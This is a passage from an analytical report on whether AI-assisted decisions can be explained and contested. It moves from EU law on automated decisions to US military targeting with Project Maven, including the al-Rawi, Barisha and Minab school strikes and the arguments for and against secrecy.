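The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions (Article 15(1)(h)). The decision must have a legal or similarly serious effect and must generally involve no meaningful human judgement.

The Court of Justice explained this right in February 2025, in a case against the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this requirement, because she could not understand it. The company might meet it by telling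 her how different data would have changed the result.

That last suggestion resembles the counterfactual explanations of Wachter and colleagues, which suit a credit score better than a face match. A misidentified person would find it more useful to know how the match was made, including the two photographs compared, the database searched and the threshold applied.

The court also ruled that a company wanting to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. National law can't simply exclude trade secrets from the right of access. This avoids the deadlock in the Bridges case, where the vendor alone decided what to reveal.

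This right may not cover a decision that a human reviews. The Court of Justice narrowed that gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily. A shop might therefore have to explain its matches if its guards remove everyone the software flags, but might not if they carefully check each match.

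The GDPR mostly doesn't apply to the police. A separate EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive, lets people ask what data the police hold about them and why, but its right of access doesn't mention the logic of automated decisions. Countries may also let the police delay or refuse an answer to protect an investigation or public security. The person can then ask the data protection authority to check on their behalf, but may learn little more than that the check took place.

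Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills part of this gap. It covers decisions based on the output of many "high-risk" AI systems, including systems for identifying people at a distance and some used in policing and border control. If such a decision seriously affects someone and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right still applies when a person has checked the system's output, so it could cover a case like Williams's. But other laws can restrict the right, and people can use it only if they know that an AI system was involved.

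Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main requirements for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing. The proposal did not postpone Article 86 itself, but it would delay the requirement to keep logs, and without logs an organisation may be unable to give an accurate explanation.

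One of those requirements is that two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law may exempt the police. Williams's match might have met this requirement, since an examiner and a supervisor both approved it.

### How the remedies do on the five tests

The table applies the five tests from earlier in the report to a person whom face recognition has misidentified.

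| Remedy | Faithful? | Covers the whole decision? | Understandable? | In time? | Grounds to contest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit's rules | Describes the actual search, not the model's reasons | Mostly; omits rank, score and other candidates | Yes, in plain language | A magistrate sees the report before issuing a warrant | Yes: a poor picture or missing evidence |
| New Jersey disclosure | Yes, if the police kept records | The search and how police used it | Often needs an expert | After charges, before trial | Yes, including other suspects |
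| The Bridges duty | Depends on how well the force tests | Covers the policy, not one match | Mainly for courts and regulators | Should come before use | Against the policy |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Must describe what was actually applied | Only the automated decision | Required by the court | Normally within a month of a request | Yes, if it identifies the data that mattered |
| Law Enforcement Directive | Shows the data, not how software used it | No | Usually | Police may delay or refuse | Wrong or unlawfully held data |
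| AI Act, Article 86 | Depends on the organisation's records | The system's role and the main elements | Required by the Act | After the decision | Yes, if the person knows to ask |

Detroit's rules have the better timing because they don't rely on the suspect to ask for anything. New Jersey gives the defence more evidence, but only after someone has been charged and possibly jailed. Combining the two would serve people like Williams better than either does alone. The magistrate would see the full candidate lists and the report on the picture, and the defence would receive both automatically.

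None of the six requires a heat map or a description of the network's internal features. An organisation could include either in an explanation under the GDPR or the AI Act, but it would still have to explain the rest of the decision.

### Where the AI Act stops

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion, in Article 2(3), depends on the system's purpose, so it covers a private contractor as well as an army. The GDPR does not cover national security either.

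The word "exclusively" matters because the same software can have several uses. If a police force borrows a face matcher from the army to look for a robber, even briefly, the Act applies to that use. If a company sells one matcher to both armies and police forces, the company must meet the Act's requirements for the police version, but the army can use the software for military purposes without following them.

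The exclusion removes the whole right under Article 86, including the right to learn that software played a part in a decision, and not just access to details an enemy could exploit. A man misidentified by face recognition could therefore demand an explanation if police arrested him for robbery, but not if soldiers detained him as an enemy fighter.

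## What records does military machine vision leave?

A man whom soldiers mistake for an enemy fighter can't rely on the AI Act, so what he or his family can find out depends on what the armed force recorded and is willing to release. The US military releases little about Project Maven, its programme for detecting objects in drone and satellite imagery. Much of what the public knows comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book about it in 2026. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, notes that the programme's budget is classified and that the programme has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years.

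### From a picture to a strike

People use the name "Maven" for two things. One is a set of computer-vision models that find vehicles, people and buildings in images. The other is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that puts those detections on a map with other intelligence and manages the steps that follow.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the platform publicly in March 2026. His demonstration, which DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes, and Manson's reporting suggest roughly this sequence:

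1. Detection: a model finds an object, such as a lorry, in a drone video or satellite image.
2. Fusion: the platform shows the detection alongside other information about the same place, such as intercepted signals. Manson put the number of data feeds at 179 in a March 2026 interview, Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*.
3. Nomination: a user turns the detection into a proposed target with a few clicks, which moves it into a workflow.
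4. Ranking: the software proposes ways to strike the target and helps users compare the available weapons.
5. Approval: a commander decides whether to strike, which includes a legal judgement.
6. Strike and assessment: forces attack, and then someone reports what happened.

The 18th Airborne Corps, an army headquarters that did much of the early targeting work with Maven, once had people at six steps of its process. Manson explains in The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026) that with Maven it cut these to two, the decision to act and the action itself. People could still supervise the other steps, but software would assist with every assessment.

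Fusing several sources can make it hard to tell afterwards what the vision model contributed. Suppose a detector marks a lorry with a score of 0.88, an analyst looks at the video and agrees, and an intercepted phone call mentions rockets nearby. The target file might then read "lorry carrying rockets, confirmed by analyst". If it doesn't record that the detector found the lorry first, a later reader will think a person did. The reader also won't know whether the analyst would have looked at that road without the detector's box on the screen.

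Users can also question the platform in ordinary language. Pigman reported in *AI at war* (April 2026) that Anthropic's language model Claude supplied this feature, but that the Pentagon planned to replace Claude after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use. Manson says that language models don't find targets in images but speed up related work. An investigator may therefore need to know what a user asked and what the model answered, as well as what the detector found.

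An official told Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. US forces struck targets more slowly than that in the 2026 war with Iran, and one of the targets on the first day was a school. Stanley said in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, that they struck 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, which is about 340 a day.

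The head of the agency that ran much of Maven said in 2025 that it could support 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. He had also praised a targeting team of 20 people. If a team of that size made 1,000 decisions in an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Kraus quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A log of those clicks would show who was responsible, but not what the officer had checked. Its timestamps could still be useful evidence, since an officer who approved a target two seconds after it appeared can't have examined it closely.

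### What "programme of record" means

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a "programme of record" by the end of September. This status gives a programme more stable funding and a settled place in the Pentagon's organisation, and has nothing to do with keeping records of strikes. Harper reports that the number of users had already grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September.

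Feinberg wrote that the change would bring rigorous testing and "clear lines of accountability for performance, oversight, and management". That could help with the problem of many hands, because three parts of the Defense Department had shared responsibility for Maven since about 2022. But in Bovens's terms, the forum is the Pentagon itself. When DefenseScoop asked about the transition, the Pentagon declined to comment, citing operational security.

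The Defense Department has less reason than South Wales Police to blame a vendor for gaps in its knowledge. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a Marine Corps message describes the platform as owned by the government and run by a contractor, with data that belong to the department. Supporters told Manson that the platform also makes data easier to audit than the older process did, which relied heavily on telephone calls. That seems plausible, since software can record every click automatically, but it doesn't establish whether the platform does so or how long it keeps the records.

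### How accurate is Maven?

The public accuracy figures for Maven come mostly from journalists and vary widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week after combat trials began in late 2017, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) relays, from The Intercept, much lower figures given in Manson's book for the first generation of models in unfamiliar terrain. Another review of the book, *Point, click, destroy*, compares Afghanistan with the Philippines. The news platform Nordot relays the comparison with soldiers that Bloomberg reported in 2024.

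| When | Conditions | Maven | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | First week of combat trials | About 80% | Not given |
| First generation of models | New terrain, uncertain conditions | Below 30%, at times below 10% | Not given |
| Date not given | Afghanistan | 70% | Not given |
| Date not given | Philippines | 30% | Not given |
| Reported in 2024 | Identifying tanks, various images | About 60% | 84% |
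| Reported in 2024 | Identifying tanks in snow | 30% | Not given |

The Philippine figure fell because people there walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models had evidently learned to recognise a person partly by their contrast with the desert, much as the classifier described earlier told wolves from huskies by the snow. A commander who knew only the Afghan figure would have expected the models to do more than twice as well as they did in the Philippines.

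"Accuracy" can also mean different things. As with the police face matcher, the share of tanks a detector finds is a separate figure from the share of its alerts that are right. Kraus reports the second figure for Maven's early detections in Somalia, more than half of which were wrong. A commander can't tell from the 60% for tanks how often an alert will be right.

These figures may be a poor guide to the models in use today. Early in the war in Ukraine, when the algorithms failed to recognise tanks in snow, the US military collected new satellite images and had contractors retrain the models overnight, Manson told Bateman. An investigator who wants the error rate of the model used in a particular strike therefore needs to know which version was running that day. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war with Iran, according to Pigman. In March 2026,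 journalists were still relying on the figures from 2024.

### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

In late January 2024, a drone attack killed three American troops at a base in Jordan. On the night of 2 February, the United States responded with strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student, heard noise overhead and stepped out of his home in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border. A missile hit a parked car a few metres away and killed him. His brother Anmar, a nurse, had to identify his remains, which took two days to gather.

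Later that month, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped identify the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said. It was apparently the first time the US military had publicly linked the technology to particular strikes.

The military released its account of the deaths slowly. In late 2024, it said the strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians. A two-line condolence letter to al-Rawi's family, dated 29 January 2025, included no explanation of how he had died. In July 2025, the Defense Department confirmed that one man had been killed and said it had contacted his family. His brother says the US military paid the family nothing.

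The monitoring group Airwars and The Independent then put Moore's statement together with the department's admission, publishing the results in March 2026 as Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike* (2026) and The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026). When they asked whether AI had caused the mistake, a Central Command spokesperson said there had been a thorough internal investigation and there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". But the spokesperson also said, "We have no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described.

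Finding no sign of AI in a file is informative only if the file would have mentioned AI had anyone used it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and says the assessments have not covered the technology used to select targets. If that is right, finding no sign of AI in them is nearly worthless as evidence. An investigator could follow the usual procedure carefully and still find "no indication" of AI after a strike that began with a Maven detection.

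The second statement is also strange, because Central Command knew the date of the strike and had investigated it. That night's list of targets should have been enough to show whether the strike was one of the 85. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, concludes that the military isn't keeping a record of its targeting assessments and can't trace the intelligence that led to a strike. Alternatively, the records may exist, but the spokesperson couldn't see them or match them to Moore's remark. In that case, the military would only need to search and release them, rather than start keeping them. Either way, al-Rawi's family has so far not learned whether the strike was one of the 85.

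According to Airwars, the 18th Airborne Corps was responsible for the strikes. Kraus reports that the corps had been testing the Maven Smart System for targeting since 2020. If Maven makes targeting easy to audit, the corps's work should have been among the easiest to trace.

None of this proves that Maven found the car. Moore spoke about the strikes as a group and didn't say how many of the 85 targets came from computer vision. Central Command said it had aimed at command centres, rocket launchers and supply facilities. The family doesn't know why a missile hit the parked car, or whether the car was the intended target.

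An expert who wanted to explain the model's part in al-Rawi's death would first need a record showing that the model had marked something at that place, and then the image, the version of the model and the threshold. The methods described earlier, including heat maps, all start from a known output, so they cannot be used without such a record.

Such a record would be just as useful if Maven had played no part. The family would know to ask about an informant, an analyst or an old map instead, and the military couldn't blame software for a human mistake. Analysts can follow the vetting rules correctly after a model has drawn their attention to the wrong place, so Central Command's statement that it found no errors in their vetting or in the estimate of likely civilian harm doesn't show whether Maven played a part.

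The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven, has since created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. Its director mentioned the label in 2025, more than a year after al-Rawi's death. The label would help an investigator only if it stayed attached when other people copied the information into a target file.

### The car at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old labourer named Barakat was going home from an olive press in a car with two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Helicopters attacked the car and killed both friends. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

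He told his story to the American broadcaster NPR that year. The military rejected his claim of harm, opened a second review after an NPR investigation, and never released the results. Maven's role became public only with Manson's book in 2026. Shabibi (2026) recounts in *Maven's dawn* that most US surveillance was pointed at the compound when Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack.

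Maven's contribution is clearer here than in al-Qaim, because the commander might not have known about the vehicle without the detection. But the detector may have worked correctly, since there was a vehicle on the road. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake was to treat the people in it as a threat. A heat map with red over the bonnet and wheels would correctly explain the detection but not that mistake. Barakat would need to know what the commander saw and heard after the alert, how long he had to decide, and why he thought the car was hostile.

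For seven years, there was no public sign that software might have been involved, so reporters who looked into the attack could ask why the helicopters had fired but had no reason to ask whether an algorithm had pointed out the car. Shabibi's account also combines two sources, Manson on the detection and NPR on the victims. The military's record of the attack could confirm that both describe the same vehicle.

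Unlike Robert Williams, Barakat had no stray remark from a detective to go on, and the US military had no duty to tell him.

### Did civilian deaths rise because of Maven?

Single cases can't show whether Maven makes strikes more or less dangerous for civilians. Airwars therefore compared the two years before and after the military introduced Maven in Somalia in December 2017. These are the counts that Bot Mutiny relays from The Intercept, with deaths per strike worked out from them:

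| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So the larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

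That rise is uncertain because the numbers are small. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in four. The counts are also minimums, and the US military has not always acknowledged the strikes.

The increase in strikes is much too large to be chance, and it is what one would expect from software meant to find more targets faster. But the rules had changed too. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. General Donald Bolduc, who led US special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for who could be targeted had "changed dramatically". The administration also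 let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths even without Maven. The dates don't separate Maven's effects well from those of the other changes, because the period "before Maven" includes about nine months under the looser rules. A better comparison would set those nine months against the months just after December 2017, when the same rules applied. That comparison would include even fewer strikes, though, and would still assume that the military used Maven once it arrived.

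That assumption is wrong for at least the beginning of the period. Special forces in Somalia found the software useless at first and disconnected it, and Manson writes that it "may as well have been in a closet". They later found it could sometimes help. In one raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom no human observer had seen. So Maven probably played no part in some of the 153 strikes, though others may have depended on it.

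Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. The figures support that conclusion, but not the stronger claim that Maven increased harm. Some of Maven's supporters believe that better software would save lives. One team member argued that ten civilians killed in Kabul in 2021, by a US drone strike that didn't involve Maven, would have lived if the military had adopted AI sooner.

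To test either belief, researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that didn't, under the same rules and in similar terrain. Airwars can count strikes and deaths from local reports and military statements, but a witness can't see whether a person or a program first noticed the target. The Pentagon rarely says which strikes used AI, and in al-Rawi's case Central Command said it didn't know.

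## Would explaining the model have accounted for the Minab school strike?

The deadliest reported strike of the 2026 war with Iran destroyed a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Central Command has said little more about it than about al-Rawi's death, but reporters have learned a good deal, mostly from officials who spoke anonymously about an internal investigation. Some of those officials say the Maven Smart System recommended the site, so the strike is a good test of what explaining the software could have prevented, and of what the families could learn from an explanation now.

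### The morning of 28 February

According to a reconstruction the news agency AP published on 2 July, bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40 a.m. on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. When staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school heard about the bombing, they phoned parents to collect their children. One father took his ten-year-old son home early, headed for the supermarket, and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

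Witnesses and officials disagree about when the school was hit and how many times. The provincial governor put the strike at around 10:45, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Airwars (2026) quotes an injured teacher who remembered the first missile at about 11:16 and another less than a minute later. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission says two cruise missiles hit the school, while Iran's education ministry counted three attacks.

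The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that the missiles were Tomahawks, which only the United States uses in this war. The UN mission concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. This finding is important because the way the military chose its targets would hardly matter if a missile had been aimed at the naval base next door and missed. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report.

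Estimates of the number of dead have come down since March:

| Source | Date | Dead | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, via AP | Early March | 168 | Most |
| Iranian officials, via The New York Times | 11 March | At least 175 | Most |
| Minab's prosecutor, via Airwars | 9 April | 156, including a foetus | 120 pupils |
| UN mission, via EconoTimes | September | 157 | 123 |
| Airwars | Updated 8 October | At least 157 | 123 |

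Airwars identified all 157 by name, and none of the 123 children was older than 13. AP had already published these figures in July, so the UN mission may have relied on the same list instead of making its own count.

### How a school stayed on a target list

The school building was once part of the neighbouring base, which belongs to the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to The New York Times, a fence went up between the two some time between 2013 and 2016. Satellite pictures also show that the watchtowers were gone and that the school had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls.

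The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets for the US military, still labelled the building as a military target when it passed its data to Central Command. Officers there used the data to create the coordinates for the strike. When The New York Times published this account of the preliminary findings, investigators did not yet know why nobody had double-checked the data.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, says at least one analyst flagged the change in 2019, but in an intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Other people reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. A US official gave AP much the same account and said the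 people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

The Decoder also cites a report that the military used seven-year-old imagery. The imagery's age may not fully explain the strike, because a picture from 2019 would have shown the fence and probably the sports field, which may have been enough for someone looking for signs of a school. Someone could also have searched the internet, since the school had a website and had been online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

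Several other checks could have caught the mistake. US targeting doctrine includes an optional step, target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether Central Command carried it out. Three sources told CNN about repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, and The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says senior officials ignored those warnings.

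Bloomberg reported that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, and linked their absence to staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter that campaigns against the Trump administration, cites Bloomberg as reporting that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian-protection office from 2024, told AP that the cuts ended the office's work on updating the list of protected sites such as schools. But the cuts can't explain everything, because he also said that people at the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date.

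### Two accounts of the part AI played

In March, the news site Semafor published *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, in which Albergotti (2026) reported that people and stale data had caused the disaster. In September, Bloomberg published a different account, which EconoTimes summarises.

| | Albergotti, 18 March | Bloomberg, September |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign | People involved in the internal review |
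| How the school became a target | Probably through a list that the US had compiled over decades | Maven recommended the site while military records still called it a Guards facility |
| What went wrong | Analysts missed changes in satellite pictures and public information about the school | Stale records, too much confidence in Maven, no civilian-harm review |
| Part played by AI | Not to blame, and might have caught the mistake | Informed a decision that people made |

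The accounts agree about the stale record. They may also agree about how the site became a target, since it could have been on the old list for years before Maven put it forward for the first day. They differ on whether Maven made the mistake more likely to go unnoticed.

Bloomberg's sources were better placed to know, because they took part in the review and spoke about six months later. Much of Albergotti's account instead infers what happened at Minab from how the military usually selects targets. But people inside the Pentagon have a reason to share the blame with a contractor. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", according to Erfan. The New York Times had also reported in March that investigators had looked at AI and that officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

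Albergotti's claim that AI would be unlikely to make this error may be true of software that examines a recent picture or searches the web. But software that draws its recommendations from a database will repeat the database's mistakes, and faster than a person would. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven cut the work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes, and that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

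Erfan also relays Bloomberg's report that some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site. If so, they relied on a check that Palantir says was not its responsibility. That would be automation bias, and blaming only the people or only the software would leave out part of the failure.

### An unpublished inquiry and a changed system

Michigan Public (2026) reported that the US opened a formal investigation in March after a preliminary assessment found it at fault. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged on 19 May that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. President Trump said in late June that he hadn't read the Pentagon's report and didn't think the US was responsible.

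On 13 July, Democratic senators demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Three days later, CNN reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) that military leaders had not ordered the intelligence review that is normally part of such an investigation. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to hold the findings back until after the midterm elections on 3 November. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had neither published them nor announced a date for doing so. After the Kabul drone strike in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

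Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have nevertheless made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also uses more public information and has tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

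These changes address the reported failures more directly than explaining a model would, because a search of public information could have turned up the school. But they also give staff a new reason to trust Maven. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are civilian buildings, and analysts working alone catch half, leaving 10. If the analysts then leave the job to Maven, 4 remain if it catches 80%, but 14 remain if it catches only 30%. If they keep looking as carefully as before, adding Maven's check won't increase the number missed and may reduce it.

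Maven also still can't correct the official databases, so a warning it raises could end up like the analyst's 2019 note, recorded in one system while the wrong entry stays in another.

### Would an explanation have stopped the strike?

The table below is analysis, not the finding of any inquiry, and it assumes the failures happened as reported. The middle columns show whether each kind of explanation would have exposed the failure before the strike.

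| Reported failure | Heat map or feature catalogue | Written rationale | Provenance record | What would answer the families now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The database listed the school as a military site | No | Only if it gave the age of the entry | Yes, if it showed when someone last checked the entry | The entry's history, with names and dates |
| The analyst's note was in a separate tool | No | No | Only if it covered both tools | The note, and a list of who could see it |
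| Maven recommended the site | Only if a vision model prompted the recommendation | Partly: it could give the reason, but not show that the reason was out of date | Yes, if it traced the recommendation to the old entry | The log of the recommendation and its approval |
| Staff trusted Maven too much | No, and it might increase their trust | No, and it might increase their trust | Partly: it could show that nobody had checked the site | Logs of what reviewers opened and for how long, and their testimony |
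| No civilian-harm specialist assessed the site | No | No | Yes, as a missing step | The orders that cut the team, and testimony from those who gave them |

If Maven took the site from a database, no model had scored a picture, so there would have been no score for a heat map to explain. If a vision model had instead examined a recent picture and labelled the site "military compound", ordinary Grad-CAM would have highlighted features such as the outer wall and left the sports field blank, because it discards evidence against a label. The version of Grad-CAM that reverses the gradients might have highlighted the sports field, but an analyst would have had to ask for it.

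A feature catalogue could have helped the model's developer before the war. If no feature in it responded to playgrounds or painted pitches, the developer would have had reason not to rely on the model to recognise schools. But the catalogue would have contained no information about the entry for this building.

A written rationale would probably have cited the database's listing of the site as a Guards facility. It would have been faithful, easy to understand and in time, but it would have repeated the mistake. A longer one might have been more dangerous. It could have added that the building stood inside the same walled compound as a Guards base, had once belonged to it, and was used by Guards families. AP's reporting supports all of those statements, but the conclusion would still have been wrong, as it was with the examiner's list of features in the Robert Williams case.

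A provenance record would have done most to expose the mistake. An officer might have seen something like "military facility, last confirmed before 2016, latest picture 2019, civilian-harm review: none". But if CNN's sources are right, leaders had already heard that their intelligence was out of date and went ahead, so another date on the screen might not have changed their minds. The record would have needed to come with a rule, for example that nobody can approve a target with an old entry until an analyst has checked a new picture.

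Machine vision might have prevented the strike without anyone explaining a model. Albergotti describes software that compares satellite pictures of a site to find changes, which could have picked out the new walls and entrance. But reviewers commonly requested this comparison only after noticing an anomaly themselves. Under that practice, the software would not have run on a site where nobody suspected anything. Military experts told Albergotti it was unclear whether anyone had requested the comparison for Minab.

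Running it on every target would have taken analysts' time as well as computing power. If it had flagged one in ten of the first day's 1,000 targets, and each had taken an analyst half an hour to check, the checks would have taken 50 hours. Ten analysts could have done that in five hours each, but one analyst would have needed more than a working week.

### What the families could learn now

In *Iran* (2026), published on 12 March, Human Rights Watch called on the United States to publish its findings, make full reparation, and discipline or prosecute those responsible. It also asked Congress to hold a hearing that would cover AI's role in choosing targets.

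The parents don't know who last confirmed the school as a military site, who read the analyst's note, whether anyone vetted the target, or who approved it. The Pentagon could answer most of these questions from its records, if it kept them, without revealing how any model works. Other answers have to come from witnesses. A log can show that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the site, but somebody has to explain to Congress or a court why the team was so small.

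It is also hard for the families to ask questions. AP reports that they feared retribution from the Iranian authorities for speaking out, and that the authorities reportedly detained people for trying to contact foreign media. The UN mission also failed to get answers. According to Shalev, it wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. A provenance record that only the Pentagon can read would help the Pentagon's own investigators but not the families.

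### What nobody has said about the vision models

No public account establishes whether a vision model processed an image of the school before the strike. Maven reportedly recommended the site, but the platform doesn't rely on image detections alone, so the recommendation may have come from other data. Reports also disagree about the role of Claude, the language model. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times says Claude helps identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets.

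Who has to explain the strike depends on whether a model was involved and how its output was used. If a model wrongly classed the school as military, its developer would have to account for the error, and a heat map of the image might help find the cause. If a model detected signs of a school and an officer dismissed them, the officer would have to justify that decision. If no model looked at the building, the families would need to hear from whoever decided that a label made before the fence went up was enough.

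## How far can armed forces open their targeting systems to scrutiny?

The Pentagon could say whether a vision model examined the school in Minab without revealing how the model works. Armed forces often resist even small disclosures like this one. They argue that enemies would learn to deceive the software, that disclosure would expose intelligence sources, that targeting decisions are made too fast to explain, or that vendors own the code. Some of these reasons justify withholding information from the public, but they are much weaker reasons for withholding it from an inspector with a security clearance.

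### What secrecy protects

An enemy who knows what a detector misses can use that knowledge to hide equipment from it. Suppose an enemy has 100 missile launchers, half of them under netting, and the detector finds 90% of uncovered launchers and 30% of covered ones. It will find 60 launchers, but only 30 if the enemy learns of the weakness and covers all 100. Heat maps, feature catalogues, thresholds and error rates by terrain could all reveal such a weakness, which is a strong reason not to publish them while the model is in use.

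The case for secrecy is much weaker for facts about one past strike. An enemy gains almost nothing by learning that software marked a particular car two years ago. Many such facts together could help an enemy more, because one who knew which of 500 targets a detector had found first could look for what those targets had in common. An armed force could reduce that risk by disclosing the software's role only in strikes that killed civilians, and only after a delay.

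Intelligence sources need protection for longer. A target file may combine a detection with an intercepted phone call, and releasing the file could reveal to the enemy which phone is being monitored. Officials can often remove the call and release the rest, though sometimes a time or place is enough to identify an informant. The need to protect sources can also limit what an inspector sees, since an ally that supplied the intercept may have forbidden the United States to share it. The inspector could still find out when the detector marked the object and who approved the strike.

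Robin Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in October 2026 that AI is shortening the time between identifying a target and striking it, and is on track to crowd out human decisions (Global Issues, *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare*, 2026). An operator with seconds to stop an incoming missile can't study a heat map, but software can log its output in a fraction of a second, and an inspector can read the log a month later.

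Armed forces also partly choose how fast they strike. Israeli officials credited their targeting system Habsora with raising the number of potential targets in Gaza from 50 a year to more than 100 a day, as Scott Sullivan, a professor at West Point, recounts in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). Buildings do not move, so an army that strikes them at that rate has often chosen that pace.

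Vendors can have a legitimate interest in keeping source code and weights from competitors. That interest doesn't justify withholding the threshold an officer chose or the record of who approved a strike. A defence ministry can also refuse to buy a detector unless the contract lets its inspectors test the model.

| Reason for secrecy | What it can justify keeping from the public | Does it also bar a cleared inspector? |
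|---|---|---|
| Enemies could deceive the detector | Thresholds, learned features, error rates by terrain | No, though each extra reader adds some risk of a leak |
| Disclosure would expose sources | Intercepts and informants, sometimes a time or place | Partly, if an ally or agency restricts who may see them |
| Decisions are too fast | Nothing; it limits explanations before a strike | No |
| Vendors own the code | Source code and weights | No, if the contract allows inspection |

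### Two journalists and a kill list

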